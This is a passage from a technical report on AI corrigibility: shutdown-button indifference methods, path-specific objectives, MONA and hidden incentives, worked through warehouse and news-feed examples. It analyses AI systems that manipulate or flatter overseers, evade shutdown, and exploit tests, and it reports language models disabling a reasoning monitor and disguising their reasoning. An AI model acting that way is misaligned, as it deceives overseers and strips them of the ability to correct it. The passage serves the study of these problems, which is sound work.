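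Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, linked world models to robustness instead. Their agent faces a decision problem in the form of a causal influence diagram. Someone changes how the variables behave, for instance by fixing one at a certain value or adding noise. The agent knows what has changed and must still choose well. Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent chooses optimally under every mixture of such changes, an outsider can reconstruct, from its choices alone, the diagram's arrows and probabilities for all the variables that affect the agent's score. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

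A system's choices can reveal probabilities, as in this example with numbers from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. Suppose the system earns a point for correctly guessing whether the manager has noticed a spoiled delivery, and that in normal conditions she notices with probability 0.7. The best guess is that she has noticed. Now suppose normal conditions hold only with probability q, and otherwise something prevents her from noticing. The probability that she has noticed is then 0.7q, so the best guess changes to "not noticed" when q falls below 5/7, the point where 0.7q equals one half. An outsider who knows only where the guess changes can divide 0.5 by 5/7 to recover the 0.7. If the system always changes its guess at the right point, its behaviour encodes that number, whether or not the system stores it explicitly.

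The theorem assumes that no single policy is best under every change and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables upstream of the score. The second assumption excludes the actual warehouse, where reports change what the manager believes. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the result still holds when the agent's actions do affect its environment.

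The method in their workshop paper takes as given how the variables directly affected by the decision respond to it. This limitation matters for overseers because, if we draw the report itself as the decision, the manager's belief is one of those variables, and the method assumes the response we want it to recover. If we draw the report as a separate box between the decision and her belief, the method can recover her response.

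Richens and colleagues replaced robustness with generality. Their agent accepts instructions to reach goals made up of several steps. Its environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent sees the current state in full. The probabilities of moving between states never change. For all goals of up to n steps, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An outsider can then recover the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

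√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With n = 51, δ = 0.1 and a true probability of one half, the error is at most about 0.11.

The outsider offers the agent a choice of goals. In the warehouse example, the agent will send the same report on a fixed number of evenings. It can bet on at most k presses or on more than k, and its first action shows which bet it has taken. The value of k at which the agent switches bets reveals roughly how often the report leads to a press. Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

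They also proved that agents concerned only with the immediate result of an action need no such model. An imperfect agent may know nothing about rare events. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent cannot fully observe. The extension to partly observed environments is relevant here because no system observes its overseer's beliefs directly.

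### Whether protecting an overseer requires a model of her

Imagine a system that keeps its overseer unmanipulated while conditions change. New managers arrive, deliveries spoil in new ways, and the night shift reads reports half asleep. By the theorem on robust agents and its extension, this system must encode how the overseer responds to reports, provided that

- its score depends on whether she has been manipulated,
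- it does well under every change to the variables upstream of that score, and
- no single policy is best under all of them.

The reconstruction includes variables that the agent never sees, so in principle the system would need something close to a model of the overseer's beliefs. The theorem on general agents requires less. If the only states are reports and button presses, the system only needs to encode how often each report leads to a press.

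A system would not need a model of its overseer if one policy worked in all conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan point out that when one policy is best under every change, an agent can be robust without learning any causal structure. Silence is such a policy if the score rewards only the absence of manipulation. If the system also has to keep the overseer informed, it will be much harder to do without facts about her. For example, a manager with ten minutes to spare will not find the spoiled deliveries among four hundred lines, even if the system sends her the complete delivery log every evening.

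The robustness condition is also very strong because it covers changes to hidden variables, including the manager's beliefs. Few people who call a system reliable have tested it across anything like that range. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal structure. A system might therefore protect its overseer in every condition its designers tested and still lack the information it would need in an untested one.

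The theorems also apply to systems that nobody designed to protect an overseer. If the manager's budget depends on what she believes, her belief affects the score, even though the score counts only orders. A sufficiently robust system must then encode how she responds, although the objective doesn't mention her and gives the system no reason to keep her well informed. A very capable system working among people may therefore learn about its overseer even when its objective leaves her out. A narrow system, or one whose score doesn't depend on her reactions, may well learn nothing about her.

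### Evidence from language models

Researchers can also look for a model inside a network. They train a small program, called a probe, to read some fact from the network's internal activity, then alter that activity and check whether the network behaves as though the fact had changed. Richens and Everitt describe an early case, a 2022 study by Li and colleagues of a language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had nonetheless learned a representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in training.

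To find a model of the overseer in the same way, researchers would look for internal activity that tracks what she believes, then check whether altering it changes what the system tells her. A successful probe isn't enough on its own. Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether the knowledge lies in the network or in the probe. Their own method can miss things that a system knows but uses badly. Language models are likely candidates for having such a model, since they learn from text that people wrote. Kumar and Garrabrant judged such systems significantly more likely to develop human models than systems trained in computer-generated worlds.

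Some language models remark during a test that someone may be testing them. A system that represents only the state of a button could not do this, because it would have no notion of a test. But a model might recognise a test from its artificial setting without knowing what the evaluators believe or what would change their minds, so such remarks do not show that the model represents their beliefs. They suggest that manipulation will be harder to measure, since a model that suspects a test may treat the evaluator differently from the people it will later work for.

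## Indifference to a shutdown button and what it leaves open

A system needs only a variable for the overseer's instruction to be indifferent to its shutdown button. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a family of methods that produce indifference through fairly simple changes to a reward. Engineers could make these changes even to a reward too complex for them to understand, and the indifference should persist in a system much more capable than the people controlling it. But a method that leaves the overseer out cannot guarantee that her judgement stays sound, and the proofs that these methods are safe have to assume that it does.

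### Compensating the system for a shutdown

Carey and Everitt divide the problem into two decisions. The system first does something that may affect the overseer, such as sending the evening report. She then gives an instruction H, where H = 1 means "continue" and H = 0 means "shut down", and the system decides whether to comply. Let RN be the reward for its ordinary task and RS the reward for shutting down properly. If the system receives RN when she lets it continue and RS when she tells it to stop, it expects

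P(H=1) · E[RN | H=1] + P(H=0) · E[RS | H=0].

Unless the two rewards are equal, the system gains by preventing a press or by provoking one.

Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, removes both incentives with a compensating payment. Whenever the overseer asks for a shutdown, the system receives RS plus

f = E[RN | H=1] − E[RS | H=0].

A request to shut down is now worth E[RS | H=0] + f. This equals E[RN | H=1], which is what the system expects if she lets it carry on. The total becomes

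P(H=1) · E[RN | H=1] + P(H=0) · E[RN | H=1] = E[RN | H=1],

because the two probabilities add up to one. In the warehouse example f is 10 − 0 = 10, which raises the candid report from 5 and the flattering one from 9 to the same value of 10. The system no longer has a reason to flatter the manager.

The size of the payment f depends only on the first decision. Once the manager has pressed the button, the system receives f whatever it does next, so only RS can affect whether it follows the instruction to stop. Carey and Everitt set RS at 0 if the system stops and −k, for some large k, if it keeps running.

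Their printed algorithm contains a slip that Carey repeats in his thesis. The last line adds f to RN, where the derivation needs RS. Taken literally, the total would be

E[RN | H=1] + P(H=0) · (E[RN | H=0] − E[RS | H=0]),

and the probability of a press would matter again.

With the correct formula, the system plans its first decision as if nobody will ever press the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain this with a coin. An agent that gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent that believes heads is impossible. Soares and colleagues pointed out that planning this way gives the system no reason to look after equipment it would use only during a shutdown. It may also hand its ordering to a second program that ignores the button, since this does no harm on evenings when nobody presses it.

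### Setting the instruction by hand

Causal indifference is meant to repair this. Carey and Everitt credit the method to Taylor (2016), in *Two Problems with Causal-Counterfactual Utility Indifference*, and they write its objective as

E[RN | do(H=1)] + E[RS | do(H=0)].

The "do" comes from causal modelling and means that someone sets the variable directly, leaving everything that came before it unchanged. Conditioning on H = 1 instead selects the occasions when the overseer actually let the system continue, and those occasions may be unusual.

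Suppose the order book is full on half of all evenings, when the system earns 10, and thin on the other half, when it earns 4. If the manager presses equally often on both kinds of evening, the average over evenings without a press is 7. Now suppose the system adopts a report that dwells on the size of the order book, which alarms her into pressing on every thin evening and no others. Every evening without a press is now a full one, so E[RN | H=1] rises to 10. The compensation rises with it, and the system receives 10 for a shutdown on an evening when continuing would have earned 4. Utility indifference has made the system indifferent to how often she presses, but it can still gain by influencing which evenings she presses on. Under do(H=1) the value is 7 with either report, because setting the instruction by hand doesn't change the mix of evenings.

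The other term, E[RS | do(H=0)], gives the system a reason to prepare for shutdown. The system has to do well if the button is pressed, however unlikely that is, so it keeps the shutdown equipment working and avoids building programs that would ignore the button. Carey and Everitt class the method as a path-specific objective because it disregards whatever the first decision achieves by influencing the instruction.

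Setting the instruction by intervention also makes the system plan for odd situations. A real manager leaves the button alone because she is content, but under do(H=1) she may want the system to stop and find that the button stays up. Taylor attributes the method's problems to strange beliefs like this about how button presses relate to people's intentions and behaviour. Telling people not to use bombs if the button fails to depress is a conceivable remedy, but Taylor considers it brittle and unrealistic. When a system plans for an overseer whose button is jammed, her next action matters to its plan, and the method does not stop the system from influencing that action.

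Neither objective mentions a person. Each contains two rewards and an instruction, and an engineer could replace the manager with a smoke alarm wired to the button without changing either objective. Both would be good enough for a smoke alarm, because a report cannot influence whether it goes off.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to people it believes are adults, and it later sells drinks to people wearing them. It loses a point if a human finds that it wrongly gave or withheld a wristband, but humans check only one person in a hundred, so the robot gives everybody a wristband in order to sell more drinks. The remedy is to count drinks only for people a human has checked. The robot gains a point if they have valid ID and loses a point if they don't. It then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

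This works because the robot cannot change anyone's age or which people the humans check. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change its probability, and their method builds the reward from such events. An overseer's verdict on the warehouse is riggable if she bases it on the system's own report, because the system can influence the verdict through what it reports.

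### Obedience, vigilance and caution

To say when a shutdown button protects someone, Carey and Everitt add the human's own utility U to the model, with 0 as a neutral level. They write S = 0 when the system and any programs it has created have shut down. This lets them state exactly the three conditions mentioned earlier:

- Obedience: P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. If the overseer asks for a shutdown, one follows.
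- Vigilance: the overseer asks for a shutdown whenever E[U | what she knows] < E[U if S=0 | what she knows].
- Caution: E[U if S=0] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does not leave the human below the neutral level.

Together these guarantee that E[U] ≥ 0. The overseer presses the button whenever her information makes continuing look worse than stopping, and the system then stops. Otherwise, continuing is expected to be at least as good. She therefore does at least as well overall as if the system had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero. Without caution, a system could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable.

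A vigilant overseer may press the button more often than necessary, so a manager who stopped the system every evening would count as vigilant. The expectation in the definition depends on what the system actually does, including what it will do later. If the system habitually leaves out spoiled deliveries, a vigilant manager has to allow for that when reading its favorable reports. Vigilance therefore depends on both the person and the system, and Carey and Everitt describe the full set of conditions as a joint property of the two.

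The guarantee provably fails if there is any chance that the overseer doesn't press the button when she should, because she could mind the outcome so much that she would have been better off with the system shut down from the start.

### What the proofs assume

Carey and Everitt then ask when the two indifference methods satisfy these conditions. Their Proposition 16 covers utility indifference and has four premises:

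1. Every first decision that maximises E[RN | H=1] leaves the overseer vigilant.
2. After any such decision, the system is still able to obey the shutdown instructions it receives.
3. Whatever the system does, both instructions remain possible.
4. Whatever the system does, shutting it down is no worse for the human than the neutral level.

Under these conditions, some penalty k makes the system cautious, keeps the overseer vigilant and ensures a weak form of obedience, in which the system obeys every shutdown instruction it actually receives but might ignore one in circumstances that never arise.

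Proposition 17, which covers causal indifference, requires less. It assumes that, for every large enough k, the best policies under the causal objective are cautious and leave the overseer vigilant, and that at least one obedient policy exists. Under these assumptions, the system is fully obedient and cautious, and the overseer remains vigilant. The system no longer needs to be able to obey after every tempting first decision, because the method already steers it away from decisions that would make obedience impossible.

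The proofs establish obedience. Suppose task rewards lie between −10 and 10, and some policy ignores one shutdown instruction in a hundred. If k is more than 2,000, the expected penalty is more than 20, which outweighs anything the policy could gain on the task. The model has only finitely many policies, so one sufficiently large k makes every disobedient policy score worse than obeying.

No choice of k does the same for vigilance. The penalty depends on whether the system is running and is the same whether or not the overseer understood her situation. Each proposition assumes vigilance as its first premise and repeats it in the conclusion. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and call it a bridging assumption.

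The assumption is sometimes reasonable. If forging a delivery log takes effort and brings the system nothing except fewer presses of the shutdown button, an indifferent system has no reason to forge one. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest that indifference methods could help discourage lying. The assumption fails when the best way to do the task also misleads the overseer.

Their own algorithm represents the overseer explicitly. It maximises the task reward subject to the constraints that the system is obedient and cautious and that the overseer is vigilant with probability one. The vigilance constraint rules out that kind of misleading conduct whenever it would stop her from being vigilant, but stating the constraint requires the human's true utility function.

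### Two methods that choose to manipulate

Carey and Everitt's Example 25 is a case in which the bridging assumption is false. A person wants the system to continue (L = 1) or to shut down (L = 0), with equal probability. Left alone, they ask for what they want. If the system manipulates them (D = 1), someone who wants a shutdown fails to ask for it half of the time. The system follows the instruction, so S = H. Carey's thesis prints the payoffs of the example:

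- task reward: γD + S, where γ is a positive number
- shutdown reward: −S
- the human's utility: S(3L − 4)

Under utility indifference, the system's choice depends only on the task reward given that the person says "continue". This reward is 1 + γ with manipulation and 1 without, so the system manipulates. It also manipulates under causal indifference. Setting H to 1 gives the same two rewards, and setting H to 0 makes the system shut down and receive 0 whether or not it has manipulated anyone.

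Carey and Everitt give the human's expected utility as −1/4, which is worse than the 0 of a shutdown, but the printed payoffs give −3/2. A quarter of the time, the person wants a shutdown, fails to ask for it and gets −4, which contributes −1. Half of the time, they want the system to continue, but the formula gives them −1 for this, which contributes −1/2. (The formula printed for the instruction also needs correcting, because under it a person who wants a shutdown never fails to ask.) The reported −1/4 comes out if continuing is worth 3/2 to a person who wants it. That value also fits the story better, since a system that left people alone would then be worth 3/4 to them, rather than −1/2 as under the printed payoffs. On either set of numbers, manipulation lowers the person's expected utility by exactly 1 and leaves them worse off than a shutdown would.

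Giving the system a bonus γ for manipulating people is a fair test of the method, because γ can stand for any gain from manipulation that doesn't come through the button, such as the larger budget that a misled manager approves. Indifference gives the system no reason either to mislead the person about shutdown or to avoid misleading them, so any other gain from misleading them, however small, is enough to make it do so.

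### The glossy report

The behavior that earns the extra reward need not be manipulative in itself. In an example invented for this report, a system draws up plans for an operator, who reads a report on each plan and can stop the plan before it runs. A plain report scores 10 and a glossy one scores 11, because the scoring rule includes a point for presentation. One plan in five is faulty, and the operator loses 20 if she doesn't stop a faulty plan. She catches a fault with probability 0.9 after the plain report and 0.3 after the glossy one, and she never stops a sound plan.

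| | Plain report | Glossy report |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she stops the plan | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Expected score if a stopped plan earns nothing | 8.2 | 10.34 |
| Score under either indifference method | 10 | 11 |
| Expected loss from faults | 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.7 × 20 = 2.8 |

The indifferent system picks the glossy report because that report earns it one more point, and its score does not include the operator's loss. Her expected loss rises from 0.4 to 2.8.

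Indifference still reduces the glossy report's advantage from 2.14 to 1, because the system no longer gains from having fewer plans stopped. If the glossy report scored only 9, a system without compensation would still choose it, with an expected score of 8.46 against 8.2 for the plain report, but an indifferent system would choose the plain one.

Whether the operator remains vigilant depends on how much a sound plan is worth to her. Suppose it is worth 2. With glossy reports she gains 1.6 on average from sound plans and loses 2.8 from faulty ones, so she would do better to stop every plan, including those in which she sees no fault. By letting them run she fails to be vigilant, and the bridging assumption is false. If a sound plan is worth 5, she gains 4 and loses 2.8, so letting the plans run is the right decision on the information she has. She is vigilant, the system is obedient, and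 stopping a plan does no harm. With these three conditions met, the theorem guarantees that she comes out ahead, and she does, by 1.2 per plan. With plain reports she would have come out ahead by 3.6, so an overseer can be vigilant in the formal sense and still be much worse informed than if the system had written a different report.

### Newer proposals

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. A shutdown shortens the course of events, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. These preferences don't depend on what the overseer understands. This agent would presumably choose the glossy report too, because the report scores higher if the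 plan runs to the end and no lower if the operator stops the plan.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) first gives the system a way to refuse an update, which can be a shutdown or a change of goal, without losing any reward. A system with this option will not give up reward to keep people from requesting an update. Hudson then changes the goal so that the system accepts updates. The reward for an action is its predicted value under the original goal if the system refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ if the system accepts them. The system receives this reward as soon as it selects the action and gives no weight to anything later, so the possibility that an update may replace its goal doesn't affect its choice.

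In Hudson's illustration, an agent on a grid walks towards a target. Its path crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown, and a button off to one side disables the tile. Under the original goal, the best plan is to walk straight to the target and refuse to shut down. Under the transformed goal, this plan has the same value as before, but walking straight there and accepting shutdown is worth δ more. Hudson proves that the transformation works for nearly any goal and does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update.

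*Corrigibility Transformation*, which Hudson presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports an experiment on three language models. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, which they could do only by exploiting the tests. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to do this. When the prompt said that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time and tried to disguise their reasoning 17% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, these figures fell to 1% and 0.1%, but the models still tried to exploit the tests about as often.

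Disguised reasoning is an attempt to mislead an overseer, so its fall is relevant to manipulation. But in this experiment, a model could gain from disguise only by avoiding shutdown, and the transformation is designed to remove that incentive. In the glossy case, the gain comes from the task. The transformed rewards would be 11 + δ for the glossy report and 10 + δ for the alternative, so the system would send the glossy report and then accept any shutdown.

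The transformed goal includes the overseer's understanding only if the original goal did. Discussing Carey and Everitt's conditions, Hudson says that the transformation covers shutting down on request, while the original goal has to cover keeping the human informed and making shutdown harmless. Hudson also notes that the method does not strictly discourage the system from preventing an update when it loses nothing by doing so, and recommends building the update channel so that the system always loses something by disrupting it. This is feasible for a switch but harder for a report, because a misleading sentence may take no more effort to write than a candid one.

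Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, comes closer to the overseer, because the objective includes a term for honesty. The system proposes an action and can wait for a human to approve it or switch the system off. Its objective adds up five terms, with weights that put the earlier ones first:

1. It waits for the human's answer.
2. It leaves the off switch as likely to work as before.
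3. Every sentence it utters is true.
4. It preserves the ability to achieve a range of other goals.
5. It is useful at its ordinary task.

A single false sentence turns the honesty term from +1 to −1, and Nayebi chooses the weights so that no gain in caution or usefulness can make up for this. The best policy therefore never lies. However, the term only compares each sentence with the state of the world and with what the system has observed. It does not measure what the human comes to believe. The short report that gives correct totals but omits the spoiled deliveries would still score +1, as would saying nothing, because neither contains a false sentence.

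When two truthful messages do equally well on the other safety terms, the system chooses between them using a usefulness term. This term equals the value of the action if the human approves it and the value of a shutdown if she doesn't, with no compensation for the difference. Suppose it were the score from the glossy example and both reports contained only true sentences. The glossy report would score 10.34 and the plain one 8.2, so the system would choose the glossy report, partly because it leads the operator to stop fewer plans. If the usefulness term were the operator's real utility, it would include the losses from faulty plans, and the plain report would score higher. For today's language models, Nayebi suggests using an ordinary reward learned from human or AI feedback as the usefulness term. Such a reward may reflect how good a report looks to whoever rates it.

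Nayebi proves that the system waits for approval whatever the human knows, even if her choices are only partly rational. To show that the human also benefits, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution and applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. A further result bounds the probability of failure when the system has learned the five terms imperfectly, where failure means acting without approval, shutting itself off, lying or doing something irreversible. This definition does not include cases where an operator approves a faulty plan after reading a truthful but glossy report.

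## Removing the incentive to influence a person's beliefs

Causal indifference stops a system from counting what it gains through the shutdown instruction. The system can still gain from the overseer's beliefs in other ways, for instance when a manager who thinks all is well approves a larger budget. A designer could therefore stop the system from counting anything it gains by changing the overseer's beliefs. This requires specifying which beliefs are meant and what the overseer would have believed if the system had acted differently.

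### Delicate state

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a part of the world delicate if it is subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are a likely example. Few designers would want to specify which party a news feed should make its readers support, and a feed designed to change readers' politics could do a lot of damage.

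They give five reasons why a reward may be hard to write:

- There may be no defensible ranking of the possible states, or it may be unethical to write one down.
- A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it.
- The reward may be unenforceable. If the delicate state is the machinery that computes the reward, a system that alters the machinery may also remove the penalty for altering it.
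- The law may forbid the reward. Paying a system to move a market price could amount to market manipulation.
- The designers may want the system to keep to a role, much as judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

A designer could in principle reward true beliefs about whether any of the manager's deliveries spoiled last week, because that question has a right answer. But how much spoilage she should tolerate depends on her preferences, so the designer has no ranking of the possible answers to write down. The enforcement problem also arises if the system's score depends on her approval, because once the system has misled her, she won't mark it down for doing so.

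Leaving her out of the reward doesn't help either, because her beliefs still affect the budget.

### The path-specific objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt change how the system scores its options. The designers choose a default action, such as sending a plain report. The system then scores every action as if the person's state were what it would have been under the default. If a is the action, ā the default, Z the person's state and U the total score, the system picks the action that maximises

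E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where Z_ā is the state that would have followed from ā. The action keeps its usual effects on everything else, and the calculation takes the system's later decisions as given. The full definition also subtracts the expected score of the default action, but that amount is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice.

The test for an incentive to influence used the same substitution. With the candid report as the default, the flattering report scores 5 instead of 9. This is no better than the candid report, so the system has no reason to prefer flattery. Because the substitution replaces her belief, it also covers the budget and anything else that depends on what she thinks.

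Here is how this works for a news feed, using invented numbers. Item X gets 5 clicks now and changes the reader's tastes so that she clicks 9 more times later. Item Y, the default, gets 6 clicks now and 4 later, and leaves her tastes unchanged.

| Item | Clicks now | Later clicks with the tastes it produces | Ordinary score | Later clicks with default tastes | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
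| X | 5 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 9 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| X, if it earned 7 now | 7 | 9 | 16 | 4 | 11 |

X wins 14 to 10 under ordinary scoring, entirely because it changes her tastes. Under path-specific scoring, Y wins 10 to 9. But if X earned 7 clicks now, it would win 11 to 10 even under path-specific scoring, and her tastes would shift just as far as before. That shift would be an incidental influence, because the feed would show X only for its immediate appeal.

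The system also still sends the glossy report from the previous section under this objective. If the plain report is the default and the operator's beliefs are the delicate state, she stops 18 per cent of plans whichever report she reads. The glossy report then scores 11 × 0.82 = 9.02 and the plain one 8.2. The glossy report's advantage has shrunk from 2.14 to 0.82, but it remains because the point for presentation raises the score by a path that does not go through her beliefs. The objective therefore keeps people safe only if their state is stable enough to withstand such side effects.

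### Having no reason to change someone

A system with this objective doesn't try to keep people as they are. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long way. But if something else makes the person fall in, this agent takes the short way, because it plans from the current situation.

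They also tried an agent that acts at random on one step in ten, so it sometimes barges by accident. It averaged 1.43 points because it used the clear path after these accidents. If the designers had known to deduct 11 points for barging, the ordinary agent would have scored −1, the path-specific agent 1 and the partly random agent 0.9.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish lacking an incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They think the first is often better, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, and a system shouldn't prevent this.

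In 2024, Max Harms proposed a stopgap closer to preservation, which would penalise an AI for changing a person's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. He conceded that this would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on AI modelled on the brain, discusses the proposal in a May 2026 post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant only what people want for its own sake, so the AI could tell him that a shop had closed, but it shouldn't tell him harrowing stories about pigs that change how much he cares about them. A path-specific objective wouldn't penalise either, but the system would gain nothing from his caring more about pigs.

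### What somebody has to know about the person

The method is attractive because designers don't have to rank beliefs as better or worse. But they must still decide which parts of the person are delicate, observe them at least roughly, and estimate what those parts would have been under the default. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt list all three as difficulties, calling the first a complicated ethical decision and noting that beliefs are hard to observe.

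They suggest three ways to make the estimate. The most principled is to simulate a policy that people trust and see how the person's state develops under it. For the warehouse, this means working out what the manager would believe after candid reports every evening. A rougher way is to assume a rule for how her beliefs develop without the system, perhaps that she grows a little more confident with each quiet week. The crudest is to record what she believes at the start and score everything as if she still believed it. This requires measuring her beliefs but not predicting them. After a year, however, the system would be planning as if she hadn't heard about the new cold store.

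Whichever method the designers use, the estimate must not depend on what the system does, or the incentive comes back.

The choice of default makes no difference in the clicks example. With X as the default, 9 clicks follow either item, and Y still wins, 15 to 14. The choice matters when a person's state changes what an action can achieve. If barging were the default in the ice cream example, the agent would plan as though the path were clear. It would take the short way and be blocked by the person still standing there.

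Experiments usually can't supply the estimate. Designers can show X to some readers and Y to others and count the clicks. But the objective concerns a reader who saw X and whose tastes developed as if she had seen Y, and there are no such readers. For effects within a single time step, there are ways round this. Over several steps, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain, a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl from 2005 rules them out. It applies whenever some variable affects the score both by a route that counts and by a route that doesn't. (The paper prints the condition the wrong way round, with a stray "no" that its own example contradicts.)

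In the warehouse, the stock on the shelves could be such a variable. If the system orders more, the fuller shelves lead directly to more sales, which should count toward the score. The manager also sees the fuller shelves, concludes that things are going well and raises the budget, and the score should exclude that effect. To compute it, the designers have to assume two stock levels on the same day, with customers responding to the higher level and the manager responding to the level the default would have left.

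A simulator can do this by running the default action, recording what the simulated manager comes to believe, and then running the other action with that belief substituted in. The result is only as accurate as the assumptions about how she reacts, some of which no experiment could confirm. A simulator that predicts a real overseer's beliefs is also a human model. Someone has to build it for training, even though the finished system need not contain a copy of it.

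### Removing the incentive without naming the person

A short horizon is the simplest alternative. A feed that counts only clicks on the item it is showing gains nothing from the reader's later tastes. It picks Y, which earns 6 clicks to X's 5, and would pick X if X earned 7. The path-specific objective leads to the same choices, but the short-horizon objective doesn't need to mention tastes.

A short horizon makes the system ignore every later effect, including those its designers want. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider it legitimate for a recommender to win its users' loyalty by serving them well, and they let it raise its score that way. A short-horizon feed has no incentive to earn loyalty, just as a short-horizon ordering system has no incentive to stock up before Christmas. A short horizon also doesn't remove the incentive to influence the manager's beliefs if the manager reads the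 report and sets the budget on the same evening, within the period that counts.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which he described with Xavier O'Rorke in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), is instead scored only on answers that nobody reads. An oracle here is a system that only answers questions. Suppose the manager asks for a forecast of next week's orders. On one evening in a hundred, chosen at random, a device withholds the forecast from everyone and later compares it automatically with the actual orders. The oracle scores points for accuracy on those evenings. On all others, the manager reads the forecast and the oracle scores nothing. The oracle therefore does best by answering as though nobody will read the forecast.

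An oracle scored on every forecast would have an incentive to make its forecasts come true. Krueger and colleagues give the example of driving up an asset's price by publicly predicting that it will rise. The counterfactual oracle can't improve its score this way, because it is scored only on answers that no one has seen. It also needs no information about the reader. But it works only for questions whose answers can be scored automatically without anyone having acted on them. A forecast of orders can be scored this way, but whether a report has given the manager a sound understanding of her warehouse can't, because she has to read the report before there is anything to score.

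### Approval in place of foresight

With a short horizon, a system can't learn long-term plans from their results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, let the overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the system receives the ordinary reward for that step plus an approval reward, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It picks the action a in state s that maximises

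r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A the approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add all the rewards that actually follow. The approval must not depend on how the action turned out, because that would let the real consequences back in.

Farquhar and colleagues were concerned with multi-step strategies that no overseer would recognise as harmful. In one experiment, they had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code, which they judged by those tests. They rewarded the tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that almost trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. Over ten training runs with each method, the MONA models earned less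 measured reward but solved the real problems much better.

Farquhar and colleagues also used causal influence diagrams to prove that a system can have an incentive to influence every later state and reward under ordinary reinforcement learning, but only the current state and the two current rewards under MONA. One of those rewards is the overseer's approval, so the system still has an incentive to make her think well of its current action. The researchers say the method doesn't cure sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear.

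In the clicks example, an editor could supply the approval. If she foresees that X will narrow the reader's tastes, she can withhold approval and the feed will show Y. If she sees only the 9 clicks that will follow and approves X because of them, X wins by 14 to 10, as it did under ordinary scoring. The feed shifts tastes over the long run only when somebody expected good results from the item. This gives some protection, but it depends on the editor foreseeing what X will do. Her judgement is also part of the score, so the system has an incentive to learn what she approves of.

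Designers may let a MONA system explain an action before the overseer rates it. The explanation gives her more information, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can also help the system win approval for a bad action. The explanation is then much like the warehouse report, except that her opinion of it counts directly toward the reward.

### Incentives that come back through training

A short horizon is also harder to enforce than it seems. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour. A short horizon hides the incentive from the learner but doesn't remove it, and another part of the training process may reveal it.

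The demonstration used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This outer loop selects learners by their performance, which includes any gains from changing their surroundings.

In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect. Cooperation represents the unwanted behaviour because the learner gives something up now to make its future easier, much as a system might flatter its overseer tonight to get a generous budget next month.

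Without the outer loop, ordinary learners almost always defected. With the outer loop and a large population, they often cooperated, although each learner still had the same reward and short horizon. Shorter intervals and larger populations made cooperation more common.

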